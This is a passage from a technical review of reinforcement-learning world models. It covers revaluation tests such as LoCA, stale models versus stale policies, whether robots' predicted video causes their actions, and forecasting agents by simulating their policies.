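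Suppose that after n trials the tree's uncertainty is 1/n plus 0.05 for each step it has to search, and the cache's is 20/n. The cache then takes over after 95 trials for an action four steps from the food, and after 380 trials for an action one step away. This matches the theory's prediction that actions close to the reward stay flexible for longer. The theory also implies that an overtrained rat may have an accurate model of the food's new value and still press the lever. The habit networks in deep active inference agents can likewise favor an old action even when the agent's model is accurate.

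In people, the evidence for the overtraining effect is weak. In *A Specific Role for Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum in Human Habit Learning*, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) trained people to press buttons for snacks, then fed them one of the snacks until they tired of it. People trained for one day pressed less for that snack, but people trained for three days did not. However, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits experimentally. *Determining the Effects of Training Duration on the Behavioral Expression of Habitual Control in Humans* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022), a preregistered study run jointly by four laboratories, found no overall effect of the amount of training. An exploratory analysis suggested that people with little stress did become more habitual with more training.

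Factors other than the length of training can shift the balance. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) made people rely more on the cache-like system by disrupting an area at the front right of the brain. Long training alone is therefore not enough to conclude that an agent acts by habit.

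### A new payoff or a new route

Devaluation changes the value of an outcome while the route to it stays the same. Some learners can adapt to a new value but not to a new route.

In a town with two bus lines, line 1 ends at the harbour, which is worth 4, and line 2 ends at the park, which is worth 2. An agent at the central station therefore takes line 1. The agent then rides both lines, but always boards at the second stop, so it never faces the choice at the station. In one version of the test, it discovers that the harbour is now worth 1. In the other, the payoffs stay the same but the lines have swapped their last stops. In both versions, line 2 becomes the better choice from the station.

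A planner with an up-to-date model switches to line 2 in both cases, and a policy without further training switches in neither. Dayan (1993) described a learner between these two in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. Its successor representation stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state s′ after starting from s:

M(s, s′) = E[Σ γ^t 1(s_t = s′)], and V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

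The term 1(s_t = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise, and R(s′) is the reward for being there. The agent learns M in advance and multiplies it by the current rewards when it chooses. With γ at 1, M's entry for line 1 records one visit to the harbour and none to the park. When the harbour's reward falls to 1, the value of line 1 immediately falls from 4 to 1, without any simulated journey. When the lines swap their last stops, the entry for line 1 still records a visit to the harbour, because rides from the second stop have not updated the station's entries.

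| How the agent chooses | After the new payoff | After the new route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with an updated model | line 2 | line 2 |
| Successor representation | line 2 | line 1 |
| Policy without further training | line 1 | line 1 |

In *The Successor Representation in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) tested how people adapt when either the rewards or the routes change. People adapted better to new rewards than to new routes, which suggests that they rely partly on stored predictions of future states. An examiner who changes only the rewards could therefore mistake stored predictions for planning.

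The stored visits also depend on how the agent behaved while it was learning them. If it had almost always gone to the harbour from everywhere in town, M would contain few visits to the park, and the agent might fail the payoff test too.

### The Local Change Adaptation test

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned revaluation into a test for machines, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). Its environments have two goals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. T1 lies in a zone that the agent can enter but not leave. The test has three phases:

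1. T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2. The agent trains from starting points everywhere and learns to head for T1.
2. T1's reward falls to 1. The agent starts only inside the zone around T1, so it experiences the new payoff and nothing else.
3. The agent trains from starting points everywhere, with T1 still at 1.

The researchers pause learning at intervals in the third phase, start the agent about halfway between the goals, and record the fraction f of attempts that reach T2 in time. The regret is the sum of (1 − f) × Δ over these evaluations, where Δ is the number of training steps between them. An agent that switches to T2 before it has trained outside the zone has a regret of 0.

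On a grid of 100 squares, an agent that learned a model and planned thoroughly with it scored 0, even when it learned ten times more slowly than usual. Q-learning, which has no model, scored about 39,500 steps. On Mountain Car, a task in which a cart with a weak engine has to climb a hill, MuZero's best result was 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), which also has no model. With other settings, MuZero scored up to 6,120. PlaNet never learned the task, so it received no score.

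MuZero failed to reach 0 even though it searches before every move. Reaching a goal took 80 to 120 steps, but with 50 simulations per move, no branch of the search tree could be longer than 50 steps. The search therefore had to rely on the value network to estimate the reward for reaching a goal.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the scoring. They measure the average return from starting points across the environment, and call an agent adaptive if it comes close to the best possible return in both phases. The agent keeps training throughout the second phase, so a Dreamer agent has time to retrain its actor in imagination. The test therefore shows whether updates to the world model eventually change the agent's behaviour, which is a weaker requirement than an immediate switch.

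Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a simulated two-jointed arm that reaches for targets, with camera images as input. Both did well in the first phase but failed to adapt in the second. PlaNet has no policy network, so a stale policy cannot explain its failure.

### Stale model or stale policy

A world model is stale if it still predicts the old outcome. A policy is stale if it still chooses as if nothing had changed, even though the world model predicts the new outcome. Both produce the same behaviour, so researchers have to look at the model's predictions to tell them apart.

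Wan and colleagues mapped the rewards that DreamerV2's model predicted across the arm's workspace. When the agent kept all its old experience, the model still overestimated T1's reward, because training mixed the new rewards with many old ones. When the researchers cleared the stored experience when T1's reward changed and replaced it with experience from random behaviour, the model learned the new reward but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

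*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) gives numbers for these maps. With a large store of experience, DreamerV2's model predicted a reward of about 2.5 for T1, where the true reward was 1. Since T2 gives 2, even a perfect planner using that model would have gone to T1. The actor made the same choice, although T2 was better in the real environment. With a small store, the model predicted about 1 for T1 but had forgotten the reward at T2.

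Their remedy discards the oldest experience only near new experience. The model then predicted about 1 for T1 and retained what it had learned about T2, and both PlaNet and DreamerV2 came close to the best possible return. PlaNet did so by searching when it acted, and DreamerV2 by retraining an actor that acts without search. Passing this test therefore does not show that an agent plans at decision time.

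The four causes of failure that Wan and colleagues identified put the fault in different places.

| Cause | What is out of date | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Planning updates values only for the states the agent visits | Value estimates far from the change | A table-based planner, and probably MuZero |
| The model predicts several steps ahead on the assumption that the agent behaves as before | Predictions of where actions lead | A table-based planner with a two-step model |
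| Old experience outweighs new | Predictions near the change | PlaNet and DreamerV2 with a large store |
| The network forgets places it no longer visits | Predictions far from the change | PlaNet and DreamerV2 with a cleared store |

The two table-based planners learned the original task as well as a third planner that did adapt to the change. After the change, the two mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, while Sarsa(λ) kept going to T1 and collected the reduced reward of 1. Judged by score alone, Sarsa(λ) would have looked more adaptable than the two planners, even though it ignored the change.

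*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) made the test harder with noisy rewards and, in one version, slippery ground around T1. Agents that keep separate models for different regions, and update only the model of the region that changed, adapted where ordinary PlaNet and Dreamer agents had failed. The slippery ground changes the effects of actions, but the fall in T1's reward alone is enough to make T2 the better goal. None of these versions tests whether an agent takes a detour when its usual route to an unchanged goal is blocked.

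### Retraining while the agent is in use

Retraining can close the gap between model and policy while the agent is operating. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that Dreamer's actor could in theory learn new behaviour entirely in imagination if the reward model is reasonable and the training data covers the relevant states and actions. Recent experiments with DreamerV3 show that much depends on those conditions.

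Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, trained a simulated two-legged walker and then doubled gravity or halved the strength of its motors. With ordinary continued training, the agent averaged 256 points after the gravity change and 173 after the motor change, measured 30,000 to 90,000 frames after each change. When it discarded all but the latest 10,000 of its roughly 150,000 stored transitions, it averaged 459 and 467. Under a milder increase in gravity, ordinary training recovered the original score of about 900 points, while an agent that discarded old experience reached only about 716. The experiment covers one task, with three runs per condition from a single trained agent, but it gives an examiner reason to doubt that continued training alone will correct a DreamerV3 agent's model.

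In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026), a DreamerV3 agent compares its 15-step predictions with what happens, and starts training again when the error in observations or rewards moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average. It trains only on experience gathered after the change. A simulated four-legged robot whose hind-leg motors had lost two thirds of their speed walked steadily again after about four minutes on average, although one run never stabilized. A model car that moved from simulation to a real track needed about eight minutes to stop driving erratically.

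Domberg and Schildbach then put socks on the car's rear wheels. Its reward fell by about 20%, but the average error in its predicted observations hardly changed, because the error was concentrated in the car's rate of turning. Someone who checks only the average could conclude that the model had nothing to learn.

*Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) updated the world model while holding the policy fixed, which neither earlier experiment did. Its agents search for coloured targets in a maze with a new layout in every episode, and see only the squares around them. During each episode the agents keep training on what they have just seen, mixed with older experience. The scores below come from the largest two-dimensional maze, where a person scored 201. TWISTER and R2I resemble DreamerV3 but have different kinds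 of memory.

| Agent | No further training | World model only | World model, actor and critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 185.0 |
| TWISTER | 72.0 | 50.2 | 240.1 |
| R2I | 171.6 | 158.5 | 244.3 |

DreamerV3 gained almost nothing when only its world model was trained, and it showed the full gain only when the actor and critic were trained too. A stale policy would produce this result, but Burchi and colleagues suggest instead that training the world model changes how the latent state encodes the maze, so an actor not trained with it receives inputs it never learned to interpret. TWISTER and R2I scored lower with an updated world model than with no updates, which staleness alone would not cause.

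The benefit also depended on how often the agent was trained. DreamerV3 scored 185.0 with one update per step, 132.1 with one every 8 steps and 79.9 with one every 32. An examiner therefore needs to know the training schedule before using the world model to predict such an agent's behaviour.

### Running the test on an agent

These results suggest a procedure for an examiner who can read the world model and control training:

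1. Train the agent until it performs well, and record its action probabilities in a set of test states. Confirm that a copy can learn the changed task when it trains on it everywhere, since otherwise a failure says nothing about revaluation.
2. Choose a change that reverses the best action in the test states, and place it where the agent cannot see it from there. Run one test with a new payoff and another with a new route.
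3. Freeze the actor and the critic. Let the world model learn from experience near the change, and keep the agent away from the test states.
4. Check the model's predictions near the change and far from it, one quantity at a time. Then run a planner in the model from the test states.
5. Return the agent to the test states with all learning off, and compare its actions with the planner's.
6. Train the actor and critic on imagined rollouts alone, and repeat the comparison at short intervals.

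When the payoff changes in a Dreamer agent, the examiner can make step 3 cleaner by training only the reward head. The actor takes no input from that head, so its probabilities cannot change, and any difference in step 5 beyond random sampling points to a mistake in the procedure. A new route usually requires training the parts that produce the latent state. The examiner should then give a second copy of the agent the same amount of training on an unchanged environment, to measure how far the actor's choices drift when there is nothing new to learn.

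| Result | Likely meaning | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The model still predicts the old outcome | Stale model, so the test has not yet reached the policy | Too little new experience |
| Model and planner are up to date, and the agent switches at once | The agent plans when it acts | It can see the change, or it takes the goal as an input and learned to follow it |
| Model and planner are up to date, and the agent switches only after imagined training | Amortized policy, which the model influences through training | The planner's value network learned at the same time as the actor |
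| Model and planner are up to date, and the agent never switches | Imagined rollouts do not cover the test states | A penalty holds the policy near its old behaviour, as in Dreamer 4 |
| The model is up to date, but the planner does not switch | The search is too short to reach the change | The value network is out of date |
| The agent switches after a new payoff but not after a new route | It stores where its actions lead | The model learned the payoff but not the route |

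Whether an agent seems to have adapted can depend on when it is tested. When Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested a neural version of Dyna on a small grid, the agents with the largest stores of experience came close to the best return soon after the change, so they would have passed a single early test. They then got worse as new experience pushed out what they knew about the rest of the grid.

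The test can also mislead if training includes many closed doors and reduced payoffs, because the policy can learn to respond to them directly and then pass without using the world model. The examiner therefore needs to know which changes appeared in training and should test the agent on one that did not.

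## Robots that predict video: does the prediction cause the action?

Most of the agents discussed so far keep their predictions in latent states, which a person has to decode. Some newer robots predict video instead. A world action model is a robot policy that learns to predict future video and actions together, and its operators can watch the predicted video before the robot moves.

Suppose such a robot has to put a cup on one of two plates. Its predicted video ends with the cup on the left-hand plate, and the robot then puts the cup there. This match doesn't show that the action depended on the video, because both come from the same camera image and instruction. A researcher could test for dependence by swapping in a video that ends with the cup on the right-hand plate, while keeping the image and instruction the same. If the robot now chooses the right-hand plate, its choice depended on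 the predicted outcome, whereas if it still chooses the left, the video was at most a forecast of the action.

### How video and action fit together

Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, define a world action model as a policy that couples its choice of action with a prediction of future observations. It differs from the world models in Dreamer and MuZero, which take an action as input and return what would follow. Many world action models predict the video from the camera image o and the instruction l alone, and learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of people operating robots. They rely on an identity from probability theory:

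p(a | o, l) = ∫ p(v | o, l) p(a | o, l, v) dv

The left side is a policy that goes straight from image and instruction to actions a. The right side first predicts a video v and then infers the actions that go with it. Both sides describe the same behaviour. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) makes this point about models that learn only from demonstrations, and contrasts them with planners. In the cup example, the video is evidence that people in similar recordings usually went left, not that the robot compared the two plates.

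Most of these models generate both video and actions by removing noise. During training, the program mixes a clean value y with random noise ε to get (1 − τ)y + τε, where τ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), and the network learns to predict ε − y. If y is 0.2 and ε is 1.0, the mixture at τ = 0.5 is 0.6 and the network should predict 0.8. Subtracting 0.5 × 0.8 from the mixture recovers 0.2. When the robot acts, the network starts from pure noise and takes perhaps ten such steps. An attention mask, which controls which parts of the network can use information from which other parts, determines whether the network can use the unfinished video when it generates actions.

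| Design | What happens when the robot acts | Can the video affect the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Video first | The model generates a video, then infers actions from it | Yes |
| Joint | The model generates video and actions together | Yes, and the actions can also affect the video |
| Action first | The model generates actions, then a video of what follows | No |
| Video in training only | The model generates actions without any video | No |

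When a model chooses its actions before generating the video, the video may be an excellent forecast because it is based on those actions, but it can't be the reason for them. Some video-first designs stop generating the video early and pass the video network's internal features to the action network. Zhang and colleagues point out that this saves time but makes the prediction harder to inspect.

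Even when a robot generates a video before acting, its action need not follow the video closely. The robot in *Say, Dream, and Act* (2026) uses its generated video as an example rather than a command. Its action network also receives real camera images so that it can correct spatial errors in the video. A mismatch between the video and the movement may therefore be an intended correction.

### Fast-WAM

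In *Fast-WAM* (March 2026), Yuan, Dong and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the company Galaxea AI tested whether a robot needs to predict video when it acts, or only benefits from having learned to. They trained four versions of a model that combines a pretrained video generator of 5 billion parameters with an action network of 1 billion. The version called Fast-WAM learns to predict video, but a mask keeps the action network from using the future frames even during training, so the robot can skip video prediction when it acts. Two other versions predict video at run time, and the fourth is trained without video prediction.

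They tested the versions on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark of more than 50 two-arm tasks, and on LIBERO, which has 40 single-arm tasks.

| Version | RoboTwin success | LIBERO success |
|---|---|---|
| Video in training only (Fast-WAM) | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video prediction in training | 83.8% | 93.5% |

In Fast-WAM, learning to predict video raised the RoboTwin score by eight points, but predicting video at run time did not raise it further. Skipping the run-time prediction cut the time per decision to 190 milliseconds, from 810 for the version that predicts video first. Without the video training, a real robot folded towels successfully only 10% of the time. MuZero's search also helped mostly during training.

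The policies have similar average scores, but their results differ widely on individual tasks. In uncluttered scenes, Fast-WAM opened a microwave in 62% of trials, the video-first version in 54% and the joint version in 3%. Fast-WAM pressed a stapler in 90% of trials, while the other two succeeded in about half. The joint version was better at hanging up a mug, with 71% against 58%.

### When the scene is unfamiliar

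RoboTwin and LIBERO test robots on tasks they trained on. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (September 2026), Zhou, Ni and colleagues also tested policies under other conditions. They trained pairs of policies that differed only in whether the mask let the actions access the future frames. One test used LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, layout and other features of the LIBERO tasks.

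| Test | With access to the future | Without access |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Changed scenes (LIBERO-Plus) | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks, no data | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| New tasks, with video but no recorded actions | 69.9% | 5.9% |

The gap is largest in the last row. Both policies could learn from the extra video what a new task looks like, but only the policy whose actions had access to the predicted future could use what it learned to choose its movements.

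Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, found a similar split the same month. Access to the future raised success on LIBERO-Plus by 16.1 points in one matched pair of policies and 14.9 in another. On familiar tasks in RoboCasa-GR1, a benchmark with a simulated humanoid robot, it lowered success by 2.3 and 4.0 points.

Other comparisons agree about unfamiliar scenes but not about familiar ones. In *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained their own versions of Fast-WAM and a joint model. The joint model led by 10.4 points on LIBERO-Plus. On a RoboCasa benchmark of 24 tabletop tasks, it led by 8.1 points when each policy had a tenth of the demonstrations and by 2.5 points when each had all of them. Across the studies, the effect of access on familiar tasks ranges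 from a loss of four points to a gain of two or three, which is small enough that training details could determine whether it is positive or negative.

*GlanceWAM* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. It argues that most world action models don't predict far enough ahead, because a scene barely changes in the 0.8 seconds that one group of actions lasts. The model instead predicts a single frame about three seconds ahead, in the background, and uses it for about four groups of actions. It succeeded in 72.2% of trials on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 64.4% for a policy with the same video training but without the predicted frame. When the frame was only 1.4 seconds ahead, success was 66.3%. On five tasks with real robots, GlanceWAM averaged 79.2% and Fast-WAM 48.0%.

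This is less of a contradiction than it seems. The simulated kitchens and objects in the test were new to the robot, which had learned from only 50 demonstrations per task. Zhou's and Li's policies also benefited from the predicted future under those conditions. Fast-WAM's near-tie was on tasks where every version's average score was already close to the ceiling.

### Altering the future inside a trained policy

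All of these comparisons involve policies that went through separate training. Tang and colleagues therefore also intervened on the generated future inside policies that had already finished training. They left the current camera frame unchanged and altered the two slots that hold the future frames in one of two ways:

- They corrupted the content by mixing random noise into each slot at strengths of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50, while preserving its average and its variance.
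- They reversed time by swapping the two slots during the last quarter, the last half or all of the denoising steps.

They then measured how much the predicted actions changed and how often the robot still succeeded. The strongest corruption of the content changed the actions by less than 1% and barely affected success.

| Effect of full time reversal | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
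| Change in actions | 2.3–2.4% | 12.8–14.4% |
| Loss of success | 6–11 points | 24–32 points |

The predicted future therefore affects the action in these policies. The order of events matters most, while damage to the picture has little effect. Even in familiar tasks, a change of about 2% in the actions lowered the success rate by at least six points, presumably because a gripper that is slightly off can miss a handle. Measuring only the actions could make the effect look negligible.

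GlanceWAM gives similar results. When Wang and colleagues set the predicted frame to zero in a trained policy, success fell from 71.5% to 61.6%. In another run they kept the correct frame but changed the input for how far ahead it lies, marking the frame as imminent. Success fell to 61.8%, so the correct frame was of little use with the wrong timing.

They also overwrote small patches of the predicted frame with the matching patches of the current frame. The actions changed most when the patch covered the point of contact, such as the gripper at the edge of a cabinet door. This test comes closest to showing that a particular part of the prediction drives the movement, although they tried it in only 12 situations.

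Zhou and colleagues tested how much of the video a policy needs. They took a trained policy that normally refines its predicted future in ten steps and stopped the refinement early, without retraining. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the policy with a single pass over pure noise beat the policy without access to the future by 8 to 90 points, depending on the test. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 points. The useful information must lie in what the video network computes internally on its first pass, before any picture has formed. GlanceWAM also did about as well with one step as with ten, although its one-step frames were visibly less sharp.

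This is a problem for anyone who watches the finished video, because the sharp detail that makes it convincing comes from steps that the action hardly needs. If a developer removes those steps from the robot, as Zhou and colleagues did in a faster design called Simple-WAM, an inspector can still run them separately to obtain a video. But the robot chose its action without that video, just as a Dreamer policy acts without the rollout that an inspector later generates from a logged state.

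These results don't prove that the video's content is irrelevant. Half-strength noise leaves much of the original prediction intact, and it doesn't depict a different destination. Testing whether the robot goes left because the video shows the left-hand plate requires an altered video that shows the other plate, clearly and in the right order.

The vocabulary can also mislead. Li and colleagues replace the predicted video with compact codes, which they call "future intentions". They define these as the predicted sequence of targets available to the action network. The network may make little use of those targets, so the term does not establish what the robot's action depends on.

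### Choosing among imagined outcomes

A world action model can also work as a planner. The robot samples several pairs of video and action from the same situation, scores each video, and carries out the action paired with the best-scoring one. The video then affects the choice by design, as long as the scores differ. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system, τ₀, that can either generate video and actions together or simulate the results of candidate actions.

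In *Beyond Visual Quality*, an Oxford-led team (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works using Cosmos Policy, a 2026 world action model, in simulated kitchens. They recorded 48 decision points across four tasks and sampled 16 candidates at each. For every candidate, they restored the simulator to the same state, carried out the candidate's first 16 actions, and let the same policy finish the task. This gave them the true outcome of all 768 candidates.

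A random choice among the candidates would succeed 68.9% of the time. An oracle that knew the outcomes would reach 79.2%. The three practical scores did no better than chance:

| How the robot chooses | Success, 48 early decisions | Success, 64 decisions throughout the task |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.9% | 50.2% |
| The model's own estimate of future reward | 66.7% | 51.6% |
| Similarity of the predicted frame to the current image | 68.8% | 50.0% |
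| A vision-language model's judgement of progress | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Oracle | 79.2% | 59.4% |

The right-hand column comes from a second experiment, in which the robot carried out all 32 predicted actions before planning again. The best score recovered 1.4 of the available 9.2 points, or about 15%, and the uncertainty range for that gain includes zero. When the researchers broke ties at random, the gain almost vanished.

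In the first experiment, the choice of candidate affected the outcome at only six of the 48 decisions. Every candidate succeeded at 32 decisions, and every candidate failed at ten. At the other six, an average of 17.7% of the candidates succeeded. The oracle's entire advantage over random choice, about 10.3 percentage points (6/48 × (1 − 0.177)), comes from these six decisions. Selecting candidates by two of the scores produced no successes at these decisions, and selecting by the third produced one. Random choice would average 1.06 successes, so six decisions are too few to show that the scores are worse than chance.

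When Yuan, Yuan and colleagues picked subsets of candidates whose actions were farther apart, the oracle's success stayed the same. The predicted videos were also hard to tell apart. Across 194 decisions, the predicted frames for different candidates differed by an average of 0.6% in their pixels. The results can't establish whether the videos failed to show the difference between success and failure, or showed it but the scores didn't reflect it.

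Larger trials compared using a single sample with choosing among four candidates at every decision. Success was 65.9% with a single sample and 66.8% with the best scoring method, again a difference within the noise. Two of the scoring methods that used a vision-language model rated all four candidates equally at 60% and 79% of decisions, respectively, and the robot then took the first one on the list. In those cases, its log would show four imagined futures and a selected one, even though the scores had not determined the choice.

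After each action, *World-Coherent Decoding* (2026) compares the chosen video with what the camera recorded and uses the mismatch to train a small predictor while the robot works. This addresses whether an imagined future is reliable, while the Oxford-led study examines whether it shows which action will succeed. Even an accurate video doesn't help the robot choose if all the candidates lead to the same result.

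### Altering the prediction and nothing else

An inspector who wants to know whether a displayed prediction drives a robot's action can combine these methods:

1. Check the code and the attention mask for a path from the predicted future to the action. If there is none, the video cannot be the cause.
2. Save the robot's state, the camera image, the instruction and the random noise from which the actions start. Record the actions, then repeat with fresh noise to measure how much they vary by themselves.
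3. Restore the saved inputs and alter only the predicted future. Try corrupting it, reversing it and replacing it with a coherent future that has a different outcome.
4. Compare the new actions with the originals, and with the variation from step 2. In a simulator, let the robot continue and record whether it succeeds.
5. Repeat the test in familiar and unfamiliar scenes.

Step 2 matters because systems differ in how much their actions vary within the same situation. In Cosmos Policy, the spread among actions sampled from one situation was 1.6% of the spread across all situations, while in RynnVLA it was 9.3%. These figures come from different benchmarks, but they suggest that a shift of the same size could be a strong response in one robot and ordinary randomness in another.

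Moving the plates and checking whether the video and the action change together doesn't establish that the prediction causes the action. The action network usually receives the camera image directly, so a change in the scene can affect the action without passing through the video. The video may also fail to change correctly. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) tested nine general video generators on pairs of scenes with a physical difference that should have changed what happened next. The generators rarely produced the right change, and some pairs of videos unfolded almost identically.

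For joint models, the inspector should alter the predicted future from the first denoising step, because the actions may be nearly finished by the last few steps and a late change could appear to have no effect. Blanking the future entirely is a cruder test, since a network may fail just because the input is unlike its training data. Substituting a coherent alternative future avoids much of this problem, and the direction in which the actions change is then also informative.

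Comparing two separately trained models cannot replace this procedure, because each policy can learn its own way to solve the task. A policy trained without a predicted future learns to get what it needs from the camera image. Its success shows that a robot can do the task without the prediction, but a policy trained with the prediction may still depend on it.

On Tang's humanoid tasks, policies with access to the predicted future scored slightly worse than policies without it. Reversing that future in the trained policies lowered their scores by another 6 to 11 points. The policies had therefore come to depend on a prediction that gave them no advantage, which the first comparison alone would not have shown.

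The intervention has the opposite limitation, since it can overstate how much the prediction helps. GlanceWAM lost 9.9 points when Wang and colleagues blanked its predicted frame, but a policy trained without one was only 7.1 points behind GlanceWAM. Developers deciding whether to build video prediction into a robot need the comparison between trained models, while someone inspecting a particular robot and its predicted video needs the intervention.

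## Forecasting the agent by running its policy in its world model

A robot that generates a video may or may not act on it. Someone who only wants to know what an agent will do next can avoid that question by running the agent's policy inside its world model to make a new prediction.

Running the policy in the world model can predict the agent's action correctly when comparing payoffs does not. In the two-corridor example, a person who compares the updated payoffs expects the agent to go right, but the simulated agent goes left, and so will the real one. The same policy chooses the actions in the simulation and in reality, and the model supplies only the simulated surroundings.

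### The procedure

With a DreamerV3 agent, the inspector can forecast as follows:

1. Copy the latent state that the agent has computed for the current situation.
2. Run the actor and the world model forward one step from there, as in Dreamer's training rollouts.
3. Decode the new latent state into an image, and record the action and the predicted reward.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for as long as the forecast should last.
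5. Run many such rollouts from the same starting point, and report how often each outcome occurs.

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents this loop as a structure that many modern world models share. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) runs a trained DreamerV2 agent for 50 imagined steps from a single observation and decodes the results into pictures.

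The number of rollouts limits what the inspector can detect. If 70 out of 100 go left, the forecast is 70%, give or take about 9 points. Rare outcomes, which may be dangerous, are easy to miss. An outcome with a 1% chance will be missing from 100 rollouts 37% of the time, and the inspector needs about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The spread across rollouts reflects only the randomness in the policy and the model. If the model wrongly predicts an open door, all 100 rollouts may go through it, and the forecast will look certain. To find such errors, the inspector can start rollouts from states logged in earlier episodes, compare them with what the agent then did, and record the accuracy for each number of steps ahead.

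### How errors build up

Suppose a forecast has a 97% chance of predicting each action correctly, given that it has predicted all the earlier ones correctly. It has about an 86% chance (0.97^5) of getting the first five actions right and about a 40% chance (0.97^30) of getting the first thirty right. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 takes thirty actions in only a second and a half.

The inspector often does not need to predict every action exactly. A forecast of an event, such as "the agent leaves the room within 30 steps", can stay accurate long after the predicted actions have gone wrong. For example, the agent may walk around a table on the opposite side from the one predicted and still reach the door.

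*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a bound on the error in the predicted state. If the model's error in a single step is at most ε, and one step of the real dynamics multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, then after k steps the simulated state is at most

ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

away from the real one. After thirty steps the bound is about 10ε if L is 0.9, 30ε if L is 1, and 165ε if L is 1.1. In a system where small differences shrink, forecasts can therefore go far ahead, while in one where they grow, even a very good model soon fails.

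The proof assumes that the real and simulated rollouts use the same actions. In a forecast, the policy picks each action from the simulated state, so L has to describe the dynamics and the policy together. A policy that steers toward the door from anywhere in the room shrinks the differences between the real and simulated states. But at a fork, a tiny error in the simulated state can make the policy choose the other corridor, and the rest of the forecast then follows a different route from the agent's. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) notes that small errors in quantities such as speed or the timing of a contact can push a rollout away from anything in the training data, and eventually into physically impossible states.

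Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured this drift in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (2026). They ran each trained model forward from the start of an episode using recorded actions, then compared the predicted latent states with those the encoder computed from the real observations. A score of 100% means the model predicted all the variation in the latent states. On a task of swinging up a pole on a cart, DreamerV3 scored 95.2% after 10 steps and 81.9% after 30 when it received the exact physical state, but only 63.8% after 10 steps when it received camera images. A single image doesn't show how fast the pole is moving, and the models estimated speeds less accurately than positions.

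High reward and accurate predictions didn't always occur together. With images, TD-MPC2 scored 29.6% on prediction after 10 steps, although it could still control the pole. LeWM, which learns to predict without reward and plans afterwards, scored 96.7% but earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when it received the physical state. However, the recorded actions came from a random controller, and a model may predict better along the paths its own agent takes, which are the paths an inspector wants to forecast.

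### Plans and simulations in Sokoban

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared simulation with reading an agent's internal computations. Their test was Sokoban with four boxes and four targets. The agent can only push boxes, so one mistake can make a level unsolvable. They trained four kinds of agent:

- MuZero, with 100 simulations per search
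- Thinker, which has a world model and learns how to use it for planning
- DRC, a recurrent network with no world model or programmed search, which plays better when it has more internal steps per move
- IMPALA, a standard agent without a world model, which typically does poorly on planning tasks

For each agent, the researchers trained a separate network on up to 50,000 recorded moves to predict the agent's next five actions. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right. The agents always took their most probable action, which removed one source of uncertainty.

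The network correctly predicted MuZero's next five actions 40% of the time when given only the current state and action, and 87% of the time when also given the most-visited line from MuZero's search tree. If every step were equally hard to predict, these figures would correspond to about 83% and 97% per step. Thinker's plans improved prediction by a similar amount. The internal activations of DRC and IMPALA improved it only moderately.

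For DRC and IMPALA, the researchers also trained a world model that the agents never used. They ran each policy in it for five steps and gave the rollout to the prediction network. The network's predictions were even more accurate than those it made for the planning agents from their plans. The model was almost perfect, so the rollout closely matched what happened next, whereas MuZero searches again after every move and may abandon its plan.

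This result helps an inspector when the agent has no world model, or has one the inspector doesn't trust, because an accurate model from another source will do. But the model's output must be something the policy can take as input. An agent that takes in images needs a model that generates images, and such a model may be hard to learn for inputs such as a self-driving car's camera footage. Dreamer's actor takes latent states as input, so its rollouts don't need to generate images.

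Chung and colleagues did not simulate the agents that plan. Forecasting five moves of an agent that searches five steps ahead would require running the model for ten steps, because the simulated agent also has to search at its last move.

They then degraded the world models in three ways:

- A much smaller network predicted that the agent could push a box through a wall.
- In a version of the game that cancelled a quarter of the agent's moves at random, the model's picture of the agent's character gradually faded.
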